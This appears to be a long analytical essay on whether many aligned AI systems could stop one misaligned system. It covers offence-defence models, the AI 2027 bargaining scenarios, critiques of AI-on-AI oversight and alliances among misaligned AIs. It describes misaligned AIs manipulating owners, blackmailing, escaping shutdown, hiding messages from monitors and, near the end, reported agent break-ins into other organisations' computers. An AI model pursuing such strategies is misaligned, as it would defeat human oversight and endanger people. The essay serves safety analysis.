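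### Where copying breaks down

Christiano thinks the most important failure is that people may not know how to align AI. If every very capable AI wanted to make paperclips, building one would be an excellent plan for someone who wanted paperclips but useless for everybody else. Even if people could align systems up to some level of capability, a misaligned system above that level would face 99 groups that were each weaker than it. A similar problem would arise if one developer solved alignment but kept the solution secret, because most of the 99 groups would then have no aligned system of the highest capability.

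People can also be a weak point for the systems that serve them. An aligned system has to keep people alive, so the threat of an engineered plague forces it to spend money on vaccines and air filters that a misaligned system doesn't need. A misaligned system can have its own weak points, because machines depend on power stations and chip factories that people could survive without. Manipulation is harder to defend against. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, a rival can redirect it by changing what the owner wants. A misaligned system might befriend a company's owner online and persuade her to let it manage her investments, and her own AI would then carry out the transfer. She could protect herself by not talking to strangers, but few people would want to live like that.

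Some strategies are open only to a system that doesn't care what they might destroy. A misaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources could threaten to ruin the whole world unless it gets half. The aligned majority can't copy this, because it would be threatening to destroy what it values. Recklessness could also give a misaligned system an advantage. Suppose an experiment would triple a system's holdings but carries a 5% chance of killing everyone on Earth. An aligned system would refuse to run it, but a misaligned one with its machines safely elsewhere might not. Christiano was less worried about recklessness, because he thought it easier to cause human extinction on purpose than by accident.

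Misaligned systems might also find it easier to work together. If one wants to prove theorems and another wants to make steel, and both can state their goals precisely, they could build a joint successor that gives equal weight to each goal. Two groups of people with vaguer values would need contracts, a board and courts. Taylor's proof relies on each group in the majority coordinating as well as the minority does, so this advantage could undermine it. People can solve this by agreeing on how to divide their gains and deciding later how to use them, which is much easier than agreeing on values.

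Finally, people want to spend resources on the present. Suppose the misaligned AI devotes all of its 1% to influencing the future, while people devote only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then accounts for 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the resources spent on influencing the future. The table gives its share in other cases.

| Part of their resources that people devote to the future | AI starts with 1% | AI starts with 10% |
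|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 10% |
| Half | 2% | 18% |
| A tenth | 9% | 53% |
| A hundredth | 50% | 92% |

Christiano considers this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic argument. Wei Dai called that too glib, arguing that if people would decide on reflection that they should have saved more, even a one-time loss could mean losing much of the universe's value. Christiano agreed that he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future. Whether the advantage occurs only once depends on how people spend. If they set aside a tenth of their wealth and let it grow, the AI's share stays at 9%. If they go on consuming most of their income every year, the advantage compounds, as a recurring alignment tax does.

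Christiano's other four failures are values that change between generations, institutions that pursue their own aims, ideas that spread because they are persuasive rather than good, and complications if some competitors live in computer simulations.

### An AI that defers to its user's mistakes

Wei Dai's main objection was that Christiano wanted an aligned system to be both corrigible and competitive in the long run, and that these goals conflict. A corrigible system is roughly one that respects what its user wants now and lets the user correct it. But people make many mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that works directly towards its user's real goals. Misaligned systems could also deliberately exploit the mistakes. People often fail to understand subtle plans, so a user might forbid the strategy that her AI needs to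 copy.

Suppose a woman owns a chain of shops, and her AI notices that a misaligned competitor is buying up long-term electricity contracts. The AI recommends doing the same. She doesn't follow its reasoning and thinks electricity has nothing to do with her business, so she tells it to open two more shops instead, and it does. Some years later, the competitor controls the region's power supply.

Christiano replied that he had broader instructions in mind, something like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control", or a general request to acquire flexible influence. Given such an instruction, the AI would buy the electricity contracts and keep them under the owner's control.

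Wei Dai was not satisfied, because Christiano had described much narrower preferences elsewhere, such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow preferences to argue that AI would be safe and on broad ones to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow descriptions applied to one step in training, which was never meant to produce a system more capable than the person overseeing it. He said the AI people eventually used would learn from an even smarter AI, and would know as much as any misaligned system about which resources were worth having. It would serve what its user would want on reflection, which may differ from what she first says.

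Another commenter found this confusing, because a person who had reflected for a long time would disagree with her present self about many things, so an AI that served her reflective self would often displease her present one. Christiano answered that he meant her "actual preferences", the ones she would want an AI to satisfy. If the AI understood people well and still decided not to defer to her, it should be right on average.

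This reply makes the AI competitive by giving it a lot of discretion, so the reply depends heavily on the AI being aligned. The shop owner has to accept purchases she doesn't understand, and "acquire influence" is close to an ideal instruction for a system with hidden aims. Wei Dai's objection therefore still holds for systems that people supervise closely, and cautious developers will probably supervise their most capable systems more closely than reckless developers do.

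Christiano also thought he should have included another failure in the essay. People might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This is worse than dropping out of the competition. If 20 of the 99 groups drop out, the other 79 still win 79/80, or almost 99%, of whatever remains in dispute. If the 20 instead give everything to the misaligned AI, it has 21% of the total.

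### Values that could lose even if alignment is solved

In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, Carlsmith asks what happens if people can make AI pursue any values they choose. He distinguishes between the people or machines who do the work, the values that direct them, and the things those values concern. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' love directs it. Carlsmith is sure that people eventually won't be able to compete with AI as workers, but their values might still compete if AI works on their behalf.

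Competition could still produce bad results in two ways. In the first, as in an arms race, both sides would prefer to have fewer weapons, so both would gain from an enforceable agreement. In the second, one side likes the bad result, so an agreement can't help in the same way. Carlsmith's example is a "locust-like" system that wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. It might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next. People would not copy this because they want to use the galaxy for something, and even a system that wanted to make paperclips would want to keep the metal.

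Carlsmith also gives more ordinary reasons why other values could be at a disadvantage. Systems that hold them may have scruples about lying and stealing, and may have to spend effort passing on their aims to successors. The most effective strategy might also involve cruelty or leave no time for reflection.

One audience member objected that such asymmetries could just as easily hurt bad values as good ones. Carlsmith partly agreed, admitting that it was a little unfair to choose the opponent from all possible sets of values, since it would be surprising if none of them had an advantage over good values. The real competitors might not include the strongest opponent. This concession matters for the claim about a single misaligned system, because its aims would be a by-product of its training and not necessarily the ones that compete best. Carlsmith still thinks competition would push systems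 towards valuing power for its own sake, though that would take time and probably many systems.

Another questioner thought that AI would develop the way products do in a market, where competition rewards companies for giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve whoever can pay, so if locust-like systems held most of the money, the market would serve them.

The danger also depends on whether attack or defence is easier in space. A commenter on the published talk thought it about 80% likely that defence is easier, and so estimated that leaving locust-like systems unrestrained would lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people make such predictions. He concludes that the best futures probably require limits on some kinds of competition, even though whoever enforces the limits could become oppressive or stop progress.

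### Two imagined bargains

Aligned and misaligned systems of similar strength might also negotiate. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes such a deal in the "slowdown" ending of its fictional scenario. The American company OpenBrain finds that its best system is misaligned, shuts it down and builds safer ones, and so loses its lead over its Chinese rival, DeepCent. However, the US government has given OpenBrain control of other American companies' computing power, so it now has half of the world's total, five times as much as DeepCent. DeepCent suspects that its own system is misaligned too, but it is afraid to slow down, so it chooses an alignment method that is supposed to reduce performance only a little, and the method fails.

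By July 2028, the United States has an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, and China has a slightly weaker misaligned one, DeepCent-2. DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and admits that it doesn't care about China. It wants to accumulate computing power, certain kinds of information and power forever. The two agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 will get the rest. Safer-4 can do almost anything on Earth, and may even overthrow the Chinese government if it gives DeepCent-2 an extra few percent of space.

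Neither system trusts the other, so they design a third, Consensus-1, whose first priority is to enforce the deal. America and China then replace their chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1, believing they are carrying out a peace treaty. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells the Chinese government only about the treaty.

In this story, the aligned side has more computing power, has solved alignment, leaves most of the work to AI and gets the larger share. A note in *AI 2027* compares the division to a game-theoretic calculation but gives no percentages. If the shares matched computing power, Safer-4 would get five-sixths of space. The deal qualifies Carlsmith's point about locusts. DeepCent-2 has rather locust-like aims, and nobody could persuade it to leave its part of space unused. It still accepts a border, because it is the weaker side and a third party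 will enforce the agreement.

The authors say this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and that they don't recommend many of the actions in it. Kokotajlo has since admitted another flaw: OpenBrain's misaligned system, Agent-4, lets people shut it down without a fight. In a follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 escapes. It allies with China's misaligned system, Deep-2, and persuades over a dozen governments to use it, partly by telling them that America wants to dominate the world. The two systems gain control of weapons, help terrorists make viruses, and then offer a deal to America's aligned system, Elara-3.

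| Scenario | Aligned system | Misaligned systems | Stronger side | Division of space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Safer-4 (US) | DeepCent-2 (China) | Aligned | Most to Safer-4, the rest to DeepCent-2 |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Elara-3 (US) | Deep-2 (China) and Agent-4 (escaped) | Aligned | 25% to Elara-3, 50% to Deep-2, 25% to Agent-4 |

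Elara-3 is on the stronger side and would probably win a war, but it accepts a quarter of space because it wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause. Like the people it represents, it also prefers a smaller certain share to a risk of losing everything. The misaligned pair cares much less about those deaths or that risk. This is the problem Christiano describes, in which a majority can't copy some threats.

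A rough calculation shows that such a bargain can be far from the balance of power. Shortly before the deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at 10%. If they care only about their expected share of space, fighting is worth 10% of space to them, and they gain from any offer above that. If Elara-3 also cared only about its expected share and ignored the harm a war would do, it would refuse anything below 90%. To accept 25%, it must think that a quarter of space is nearly as good as all of it, or that a war would be a terrible loss in itself. People can reasonably hold either view, but a misaligned rival that knows this can ask for more. The aligned side might therefore do better if it could commit in advance to refusing unfair offers.

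In the follow-up, aligned systems also have advantages. Elara-3 can argue for its own alignment more easily because it really is aligned, and a true account has fewer inconsistencies than a false one. Once American officials trust it, they give it most of their computing power, which lets it overtake Agent-4. The misaligned systems, however, can break laws and attack wherever defence is weak without waiting for permission.

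Neither scenario is good evidence that a real bargain would turn out this way. The follow-up's author borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the similar endings aren't independent evidence. In both stories, people also have to trust AI systems to negotiate a settlement that humans could hardly check. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's team has since proposed a different course in *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which America and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. Superintelligence then arrives only in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment.

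### When matching works

Aligned systems need resources comparable to those of the misaligned one, and preferably much greater. If the misaligned system holds 1%, Taylor's theorem guarantees the others 99%. If it holds 40%, they are guaranteed only half, because their 60% contains only one full group the size of the misaligned system's share. If it holds more than half, they are guaranteed nothing. The argument therefore works well when the misaligned system comes from a careless developer with a small share of the market, but not when most leading systems share the same flaw.

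Alignment methods also have to work at the misaligned system's level of capability, and enough groups must have access to them. A method that works only on last year's models would leave every group a year behind. An expensive method would also set the groups back, unless their greater wealth made up for the cost.

People have to delegate most decisions to their aligned systems, since waiting for approval becomes a greater disadvantage as AI gets faster. How much they can safely delegate depends on how well they have solved alignment, so a group that doubts its own system has to respond more slowly.

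The last condition is that aligned systems copy the strategy soon enough. Suppose the misaligned system discovers a method that doubles its holdings every month, while everyone else's stay the same until they copy it. If they copy it after three months, the system has grown from 1% of the total to 7.5%, and its share stays constant from then on. If they take seven months, it already has 56%. Copying therefore works best against strategies that take a long time to succeed and that rivals can observe in progress. It doesn't help against a single decisive attack. For example, releasing a second pathogen would not undo a pandemic, so aligned systems would have to prevent the attack or limit the damage. Christiano notes that a majority can also stop a minority's plan instead of copying it.

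## Whether many aligned systems could stop one misaligned system

Aligned systems don't have to copy a misaligned system's strategy if they can stop that strategy from working. Prevention could therefore work even where the strategy-stealing assumption fails, and even if the aligned systems grow more slowly than the misaligned one. But the aligned systems would have to protect everything the misaligned system could use to win, for as long as that system existed.

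### Measuring the offence-defence balance

People often express the offence-defence balance as a ratio of costs. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, quote a definition in which the balance is 3:1 if an attacker needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defences. They object that the ratio may change as both sides spend more, so $6 million of forces might not be enough to defeat $2 million of defences. They add that there is no single balance, because it depends on who is fighting, how, and for what.

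Even within computer security, people use "offence-defence balance" to mean several things, including how tempting an attack is, how much damage it does and how difficult it is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that an overall verdict on the balance is probably not very useful, because the goal is to favour defence more whatever the current balance is. That is sound advice for a government, but anyone estimating the chance of a disaster still needs some idea of where the balance lies.

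Aligned systems could hold most of the world's resources and still fail to stop an attack. Suppose a misaligned system puts its 1% of the world's resources into one attack, while aligned systems put a tenth of their 99% into defence. The defenders use almost ten times as much in total, but if they have to protect 50 targets separately, each target gets about 0.2%, and the attacker has five times as much at the target it chooses. By an old rule of thumb, an army needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack, so this attack would succeed. It would fail if the aligned systems put 30% of their resources into defence, or if one defence protected every target. Software patches come close to protecting every target because copying them takes almost no resources.

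### Why more effort can help attackers first and defenders later

If a network has 100 independent weaknesses and an attacker needs only one, defenders who close each weakness with probability 90% will almost certainly leave an opening. At 99%, they leave a tenth as many weaknesses open on average, but the chance that at least one remains is still 63% (1 − 0.99^100). At 99.99%, the chance falls to 1%.

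In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of this problem, the attacker has to search for weaknesses too. A "zero day" is a flaw that the attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Let N be the number of flaws in the defenders' systems, A the number the attacker finds and D the number the defenders find. If the two sides search independently, the attacker can expect this many zero days:

A × (N − D)/N

The table applies the formula to 100 flaws when both sides search equally hard. The last column gives the probability that the attacker has at least one zero day, treating the flaws as independent.

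| Share of flaws that each side finds | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

At first the attacker and the defenders rarely find the same software flaws, so more effort on both sides gives the attacker more zero days. Once the defenders have found most of the flaws, the attacker has few left to discover. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the attacker exploits gaps in a front until the defender has enough troops to fill them. In 1940 Germany invaded France around the end of the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that France had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. If both sides had had twice the resources, France would plausibly have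 done better.

An attacker who needs only one zero day keeps the advantage long after the average number of zero days starts to fall. That average peaks when each side finds half of the flaws, but the chance of at least one zero day stays above 99.9% until the defenders have found well over 90% of the flaws. AI could therefore make attacks on computer systems easier for years, even if it eventually lets defenders win.

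The model also leaves out new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appear. AI that writes a lot of software quickly will add flaws as well as find them. But AI tools may be more alike than human searchers, and if both sides find the same flaws, the defenders can patch them all. Similarity between different developers' models would therefore help here, although it also makes shared failures more likely.

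The number of aligned systems matters only if they find different flaws and share what they find. Suppose there are 100 flaws, 99 aligned systems each find a random five, and a misaligned system also finds five. Together, the aligned systems miss only 0.6% of the flaws, so the misaligned system has about a 3% chance of knowing one that nobody has patched. If the 99 systems are so alike that they all find the same five, the misaligned system can expect to know almost five unpatched flaws, as long as it searches differently from them.

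These calculations assume that defenders make an effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that any attacker will beat a defender who spends nothing, and that many organisations lag far behind the best. A small company benefits when Apple or Google improves the products it uses, but it often also runs its own software, which nobody else will protect. If the attacker in the table finds 90 flaws and such a company finds 10, the attacker has 81 zero days. A misaligned system looking for computing power or money could attack only poorly defended companies.

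Tools for defence can also help attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of software that detects vulnerabilities, which a malicious user can run on somebody else's systems. An aligned developer that releases such a tool to everyone will help careful organisations patch their software but leave the others more exposed than before.

### When defence takes too long

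*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that attackers have a large advantage in biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people are still developing a cure. If infections double every five days, they grow about a millionfold in 100 days. An aligned system that cut the time needed for a vaccine from 100 days to 50 would save many lives, but infections would still grow about a thousandfold before the vaccine was ready.

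Having a more capable system than the attacker may not help a defender much. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very good model of proteins might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model designed. A lead also becomes less useful as performance in a field approaches its limit, because the attacker's system is then almost as good as the defender's.

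Missiles are also hard to defend against. During the Cold War, the American Strategic Defense Initiative tried to make nuclear missiles useless by intercepting them, but it failed despite heavy spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence follows the pattern in which more effort eventually favours the defender. States have relied on the threat of retaliation instead. That threat could deter a misaligned system only if the system had something to lose and the defenders could find it.

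The evidence that attackers have the advantage in biology is fairly weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that they currently do and that AI may increase their advantage, and calls the wider problem of how to steer the balance an open question. Air filters, protective equipment and checks on orders for dangerous genetic material also reduce the danger before anyone has identified the pathogen or found a cure. These defences take years to put in place, however, so aligned systems would need to start well before the attack.

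### Byrnes's case against relying on good AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks people and their aligned AI would probably lose to out-of-control systems. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he supposes for the sake of argument that alignment has an easy technical solution, and still thinks an AI takeover is likely. He argues that people won't always use the solution, and that someone will build a system that single-mindedly pursues a goal, perhaps to make money or win a war, perhaps because they trust a safeguard that doesn't work, or just to see what happens. He therefore expects a world with both aligned and out-of-control systems, and thinks the outcome will depend on the offence-defence balance, regulation and many other things.

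Byrnes argued for pessimism in an earlier essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). An AI-generated abstract gives four reasons why good AI might fail to protect people: attack is often easier than defence, people don't trust their good AI enough, the defenders lack resources, and the defenders need to stop bad AI from being created at all. According to the abstract, better computer security, global coordination and a more resilient society would probably not be enough, and the remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or giving friendly AI the power to act without human correction.

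The problem of trust would remain even if the defensive system were aligned and very accurate. Suppose it monitors a power grid, detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless events. If one suspicious event in a thousand is a real attack, only about 9% of its alarms are real. An operator who has to shut down a city's electricity at every alarm will soon stop obeying, since most of them are false. The system could do better by first requesting less disruptive precautions, such as disconnecting one computer, but a fast attacker might succeed in the time this takes.

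Legal limits also favour a misaligned system. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) points out that the owners of an aligned system have to obey the law and are liable for what it does, whereas a misaligned system can break into servers and pay people with stolen money. A private security company's AI could protect its clients' computers but do little outside them. A police AI could act only after a crime and within one country. A military or secret-service AI could go further, but a foreign government might treat its actions as an act of war.

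The law gives defenders advantages as well. Aligned systems can openly use money, staff and communication networks, and people are more likely to believe them and cooperate with them. Governments can also change the law, though new powers for defensive AI would carry their own dangers. Having to obey the law limits defenders most when the misaligned system's owner wants it to take over, or doesn't believe it is dangerous, because they can't get the owner's permission to stop it. If the system gains power by persuasion and trade, it may not break any law until it is too late to stop.

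Barten and Martin favour several imperfect layers of defence, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks let through one in a thousand. But a misaligned system may need to win in just one domain, such as biology or control of weapons. If it tries ten domains that each have these three layers, its chance of winning at least once is about 1%. If one of the ten has a single layer, its chance rises to about 11%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the weaker domain, so extra protection for the other nine would barely reduce it.

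The two authors conclude that the balance is uncertain, and that people could face an existential threat in a world of many AI systems even after solving alignment. Their essay is an argument without measurements, and they wrote part of it with the help of AI. In a comment, the researcher Seth Herd objects that its defences would work against AGI but not against a system that can invent truly superhuman strategies. He expects them to add months or years of safety, which could still be very valuable if people used the time to make more systems safe.

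### The historical record

Nora Belrose, who with Quintin Pope had put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, replied to Byrnes that good people have kept bad ones more or less under control for thousands of years. She considers this strong evidence that good AI can keep rogue AI under control in the same way. She found the evidence on the offence-defence balance mixed, but weakly expected it to favour defence, mainly because power tends to become centralised.

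Belrose's argument applies well to the claim because both concern a few bad actors among many decent ones. Murderers exist in every large society but hardly ever take control of one. Most people don't have to be stronger or cleverer than a murderer, because they can call the police. Aligned systems might similarly pool their information and support an authority strong enough to deal with any single system.

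But human criminals are easier to contain than AI because they can't copy themselves, they need the same air and food as everyone else, and none is vastly more intelligent than the police. Slavery, genocide and the Spanish conquest of much of the Americas are also evidence that a group with a real advantage in power can overcome a much larger one. The Spanish forces were small but had better weapons and local allies.

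Keeping misaligned systems "more or less under control" may also not be enough. Societies survive thousands of murders a year because each one does limited damage. If a single failure could be permanent, even a 1% chance of failure each year would mean about a 63% chance over a century. The historical record is evidence that a misaligned system with ordinary abilities would be unlikely to defeat many aligned ones, but it is much less informative about a system that could cause a global catastrophe from a single laboratory.

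### Striking first

Aligned systems might also attack one another. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd imagines that every group has an AI that follows its orders and can soon improve itself. He argues that whichever group attacks first will probably win, by hiding while its AI's abilities grow exponentially. He therefore expects the first groups with such AI to try a "pivotal act", a drastic step that stops others from building it. A vicious person with an obedient system could also attack, so the danger doesn't depend on misalignment.

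This argument depends on attack being easier than defence. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* uses the example of tiny machines that could kill everyone. If similar machines could reliably stop them, building those defences would make at least as much sense as striking first. The advantage of moving first is separate from the offence-defence balance, as Garfinkel and Dafoe note. A fortress, for example, may be easy to capture by surprise even if it is very hard to capture once its garrison is awake. Herd's conclusion would be weaker if aligned systems could survive a first attack and respond, because an attacker would then gain much less from secrecy.

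### Godzilla against Mega-Godzilla

Some researchers object to any plan in which one AI protects people from another. In *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth compares such plans to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from destroying Tokyo. He argues that something unexpected always happens and that these plans can't recover from it. If people use one AI to oversee another because they can't spot the problems themselves, they also can't tell when the overseer has missed one.

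Many readers replied that engineers often build reliable systems out of unreliable parts. Data-storage companies, for example, keep several copies of their data and use codes that detect and correct errors. One reader suggested an overseer that could only switch off the other AI. If the overseer fails, people are no worse off than without it, apart from its cost and the risk that trusting it will make them careless.

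Wentworth answered that error correction rests on a mature theory of information, and that nothing comparable exists for alignment. He also expected AI overseers to fail together, for instance when a system starts to think in a way none of them has encountered. Suppose ten overseers each miss a fifth of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss about one dangerous action in ten million. But if 5% of dangerous actions fall into a shared blind spot, at least 5% will get through, and adding more overseers of the same kind won't catch them.

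He mainly objected to plans that depend on AI oversight for most of their safety. He accepted that people might make such a plan work if they could see clearly what an AI was thinking, but most of the safety would then come from their ability to see its thinking. He had no such objection to AI that helps human researchers.

Wentworth's objection applies less directly if most systems really are aligned, because it assumes that the defending system, his Godzilla, is itself dangerous. But people would still need to know which systems were aligned before giving them power over the others, and a mistake could give that power to the misaligned system.

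### Whether many systems are safer than two

One reader argued that competition among many AI systems would give people influence, because people who hold something of value to the systems can help the most cooperative ones win. Similarly, customers do better when companies compete for them, and small countries do better when several great powers want their support. The reader also pointed out that the same total power can belong to one system or be divided among several, so more systems need not mean more total power.

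Wentworth thought that people would have too little to offer. He compared them to a fly around a fight between giants, because even human-level AI could copy itself cheaply and soon become far more powerful than its makers. People have more influence early on, while AI still needs their chip factories, electricity and legal permission. If they use that period to support well-tested systems, those systems may still protect them after they lose that influence. Customers can change companies, but people might be unable to leave an AI system that already controlled their electricity.

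*Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* (2022) compares four hypothetical worlds. The first has one AGI with a 10% chance of being aligned. The others have 10, 100 and 10,000 AGIs of roughly equal ability, of which exactly a tenth are aligned. The author suggests that enough aligned systems working towards the same goal might overcome misaligned systems working towards different ones. One reader put the chance of survival at almost 10% in the first world and practically zero in the others. Another warned that a war between AI systems could be worse than domination by one, because a misaligned system might torture people to blackmail its aligned rivals.

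None of these worlds has an aligned majority, so these replies don't refute the idea that nine aligned systems could contain a tenth. The tenth could still resort to blackmail, which works on anyone who cares about the hostages. A third reader noted that a "10% chance of alignment" usually means that either all the systems will be aligned or none will, so building more of them would change very little.

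### Alliances among misaligned systems

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that misaligned systems would join forces even if each had its own aims, so people couldn't count on playing them off against one another. Superhuman systems might coordinate by inspecting one another's code, hiding messages in ordinary text, or predicting one another's choices because they reason alike. They could also build a joint successor of the kind Christiano describes. People couldn't join that deal because they couldn't check whether the successor shared their values.

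The essay's main argument does not depend on any of these abilities. Powerful parties often talk to each other faster and more easily than to weaker ones, so they can settle their differences in ways that leave the weaker parties worse off. The author imagines a tribe that tries to set two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other, but they meet far more often than either meets the tribe. Each learns of the scheme, and they eventually make a better bargain with each other.

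A critic replied that real colonial powers fought each other constantly, and that some Native American peoples did much better than others, probably in part because of the allies they chose. The critic also expected partly aligned systems to form a coalition around the interests they share with people, much as the Allies did around democracy in the Second World War. The author agreed that this position was stronger than the one the essay attacks, but asked how often colonised peoples had gained by playing both sides.

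Another reader thought developers could prevent such alliances by splitting AI's work into short, separate tasks. A system that spends a fraction of a second on a patient's treatment and then forgets everything has little chance to conspire. This might work for a hospital, but many companies want agents that work for days and remember what they have done, and those agents would have more time to find partners.

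The argument about faster negotiation is much weaker if some capable systems are aligned, because they can negotiate on people's behalf as quickly as the misaligned ones can negotiate for themselves. They could also offer a misaligned system a secure share of resources for exposing the others, which it might prefer to a risky rebellion. An alliance of misaligned systems remains dangerous because its members can pool their resources. If three of ten equal systems are misaligned, each alone faces rivals with nine times its resources, but the three together face rivals with only 2.3 times theirs.

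### What the break-ins of 2026 show about containment

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows that even a well-funded leading developer can fail to keep its systems off other people's computers. The large number of agents also matters, because a defender has to deal with every copy of a model at once, even though the copies count as one system when estimating the chance of misalignment.

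The attack is much weaker evidence about a system that seeks power. Such a system would have to keep the access it gained, use it to get more resources and resist attempts to shut it down. Breaking in could be a step towards this, but a capable agent might also break in to finish an assigned task, as Anthropic's models did in the misconfigured security tests. OpenAI kept enough control over its systems to pause training later that year. Success against one company also doesn't show that the agents could have beaten many defenders who knew about them and were working together.

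A defence that fails once in tens of thousands of attempts is not good enough for systems that run millions of times. Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500 runs of its faulty tests, and at that rate a million runs would produce about 43. This rate is a poor guide to everyday use, because most ordinary work gives a model far less reason to attack anything.

Slow detection would help a misaligned system. Roughly two months passed between Gemini's break-ins and Irregular's warning to AI companies about the fault in its tests. A misaligned system that doubled its resources every month could have quadrupled them in that time. It would also have tried to hide what it was doing, which nobody has accused Gemini of.

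OpenAI has used AI agents to test its own restrictions, which shows how AI can help with defence. Those tests and the review by METR and Redwood Research both found new flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders who still find new flaws whenever they look are probably far from having found nearly all of them. Repeated searches that found almost nothing would be better evidence that OpenAI could contain its own agents.
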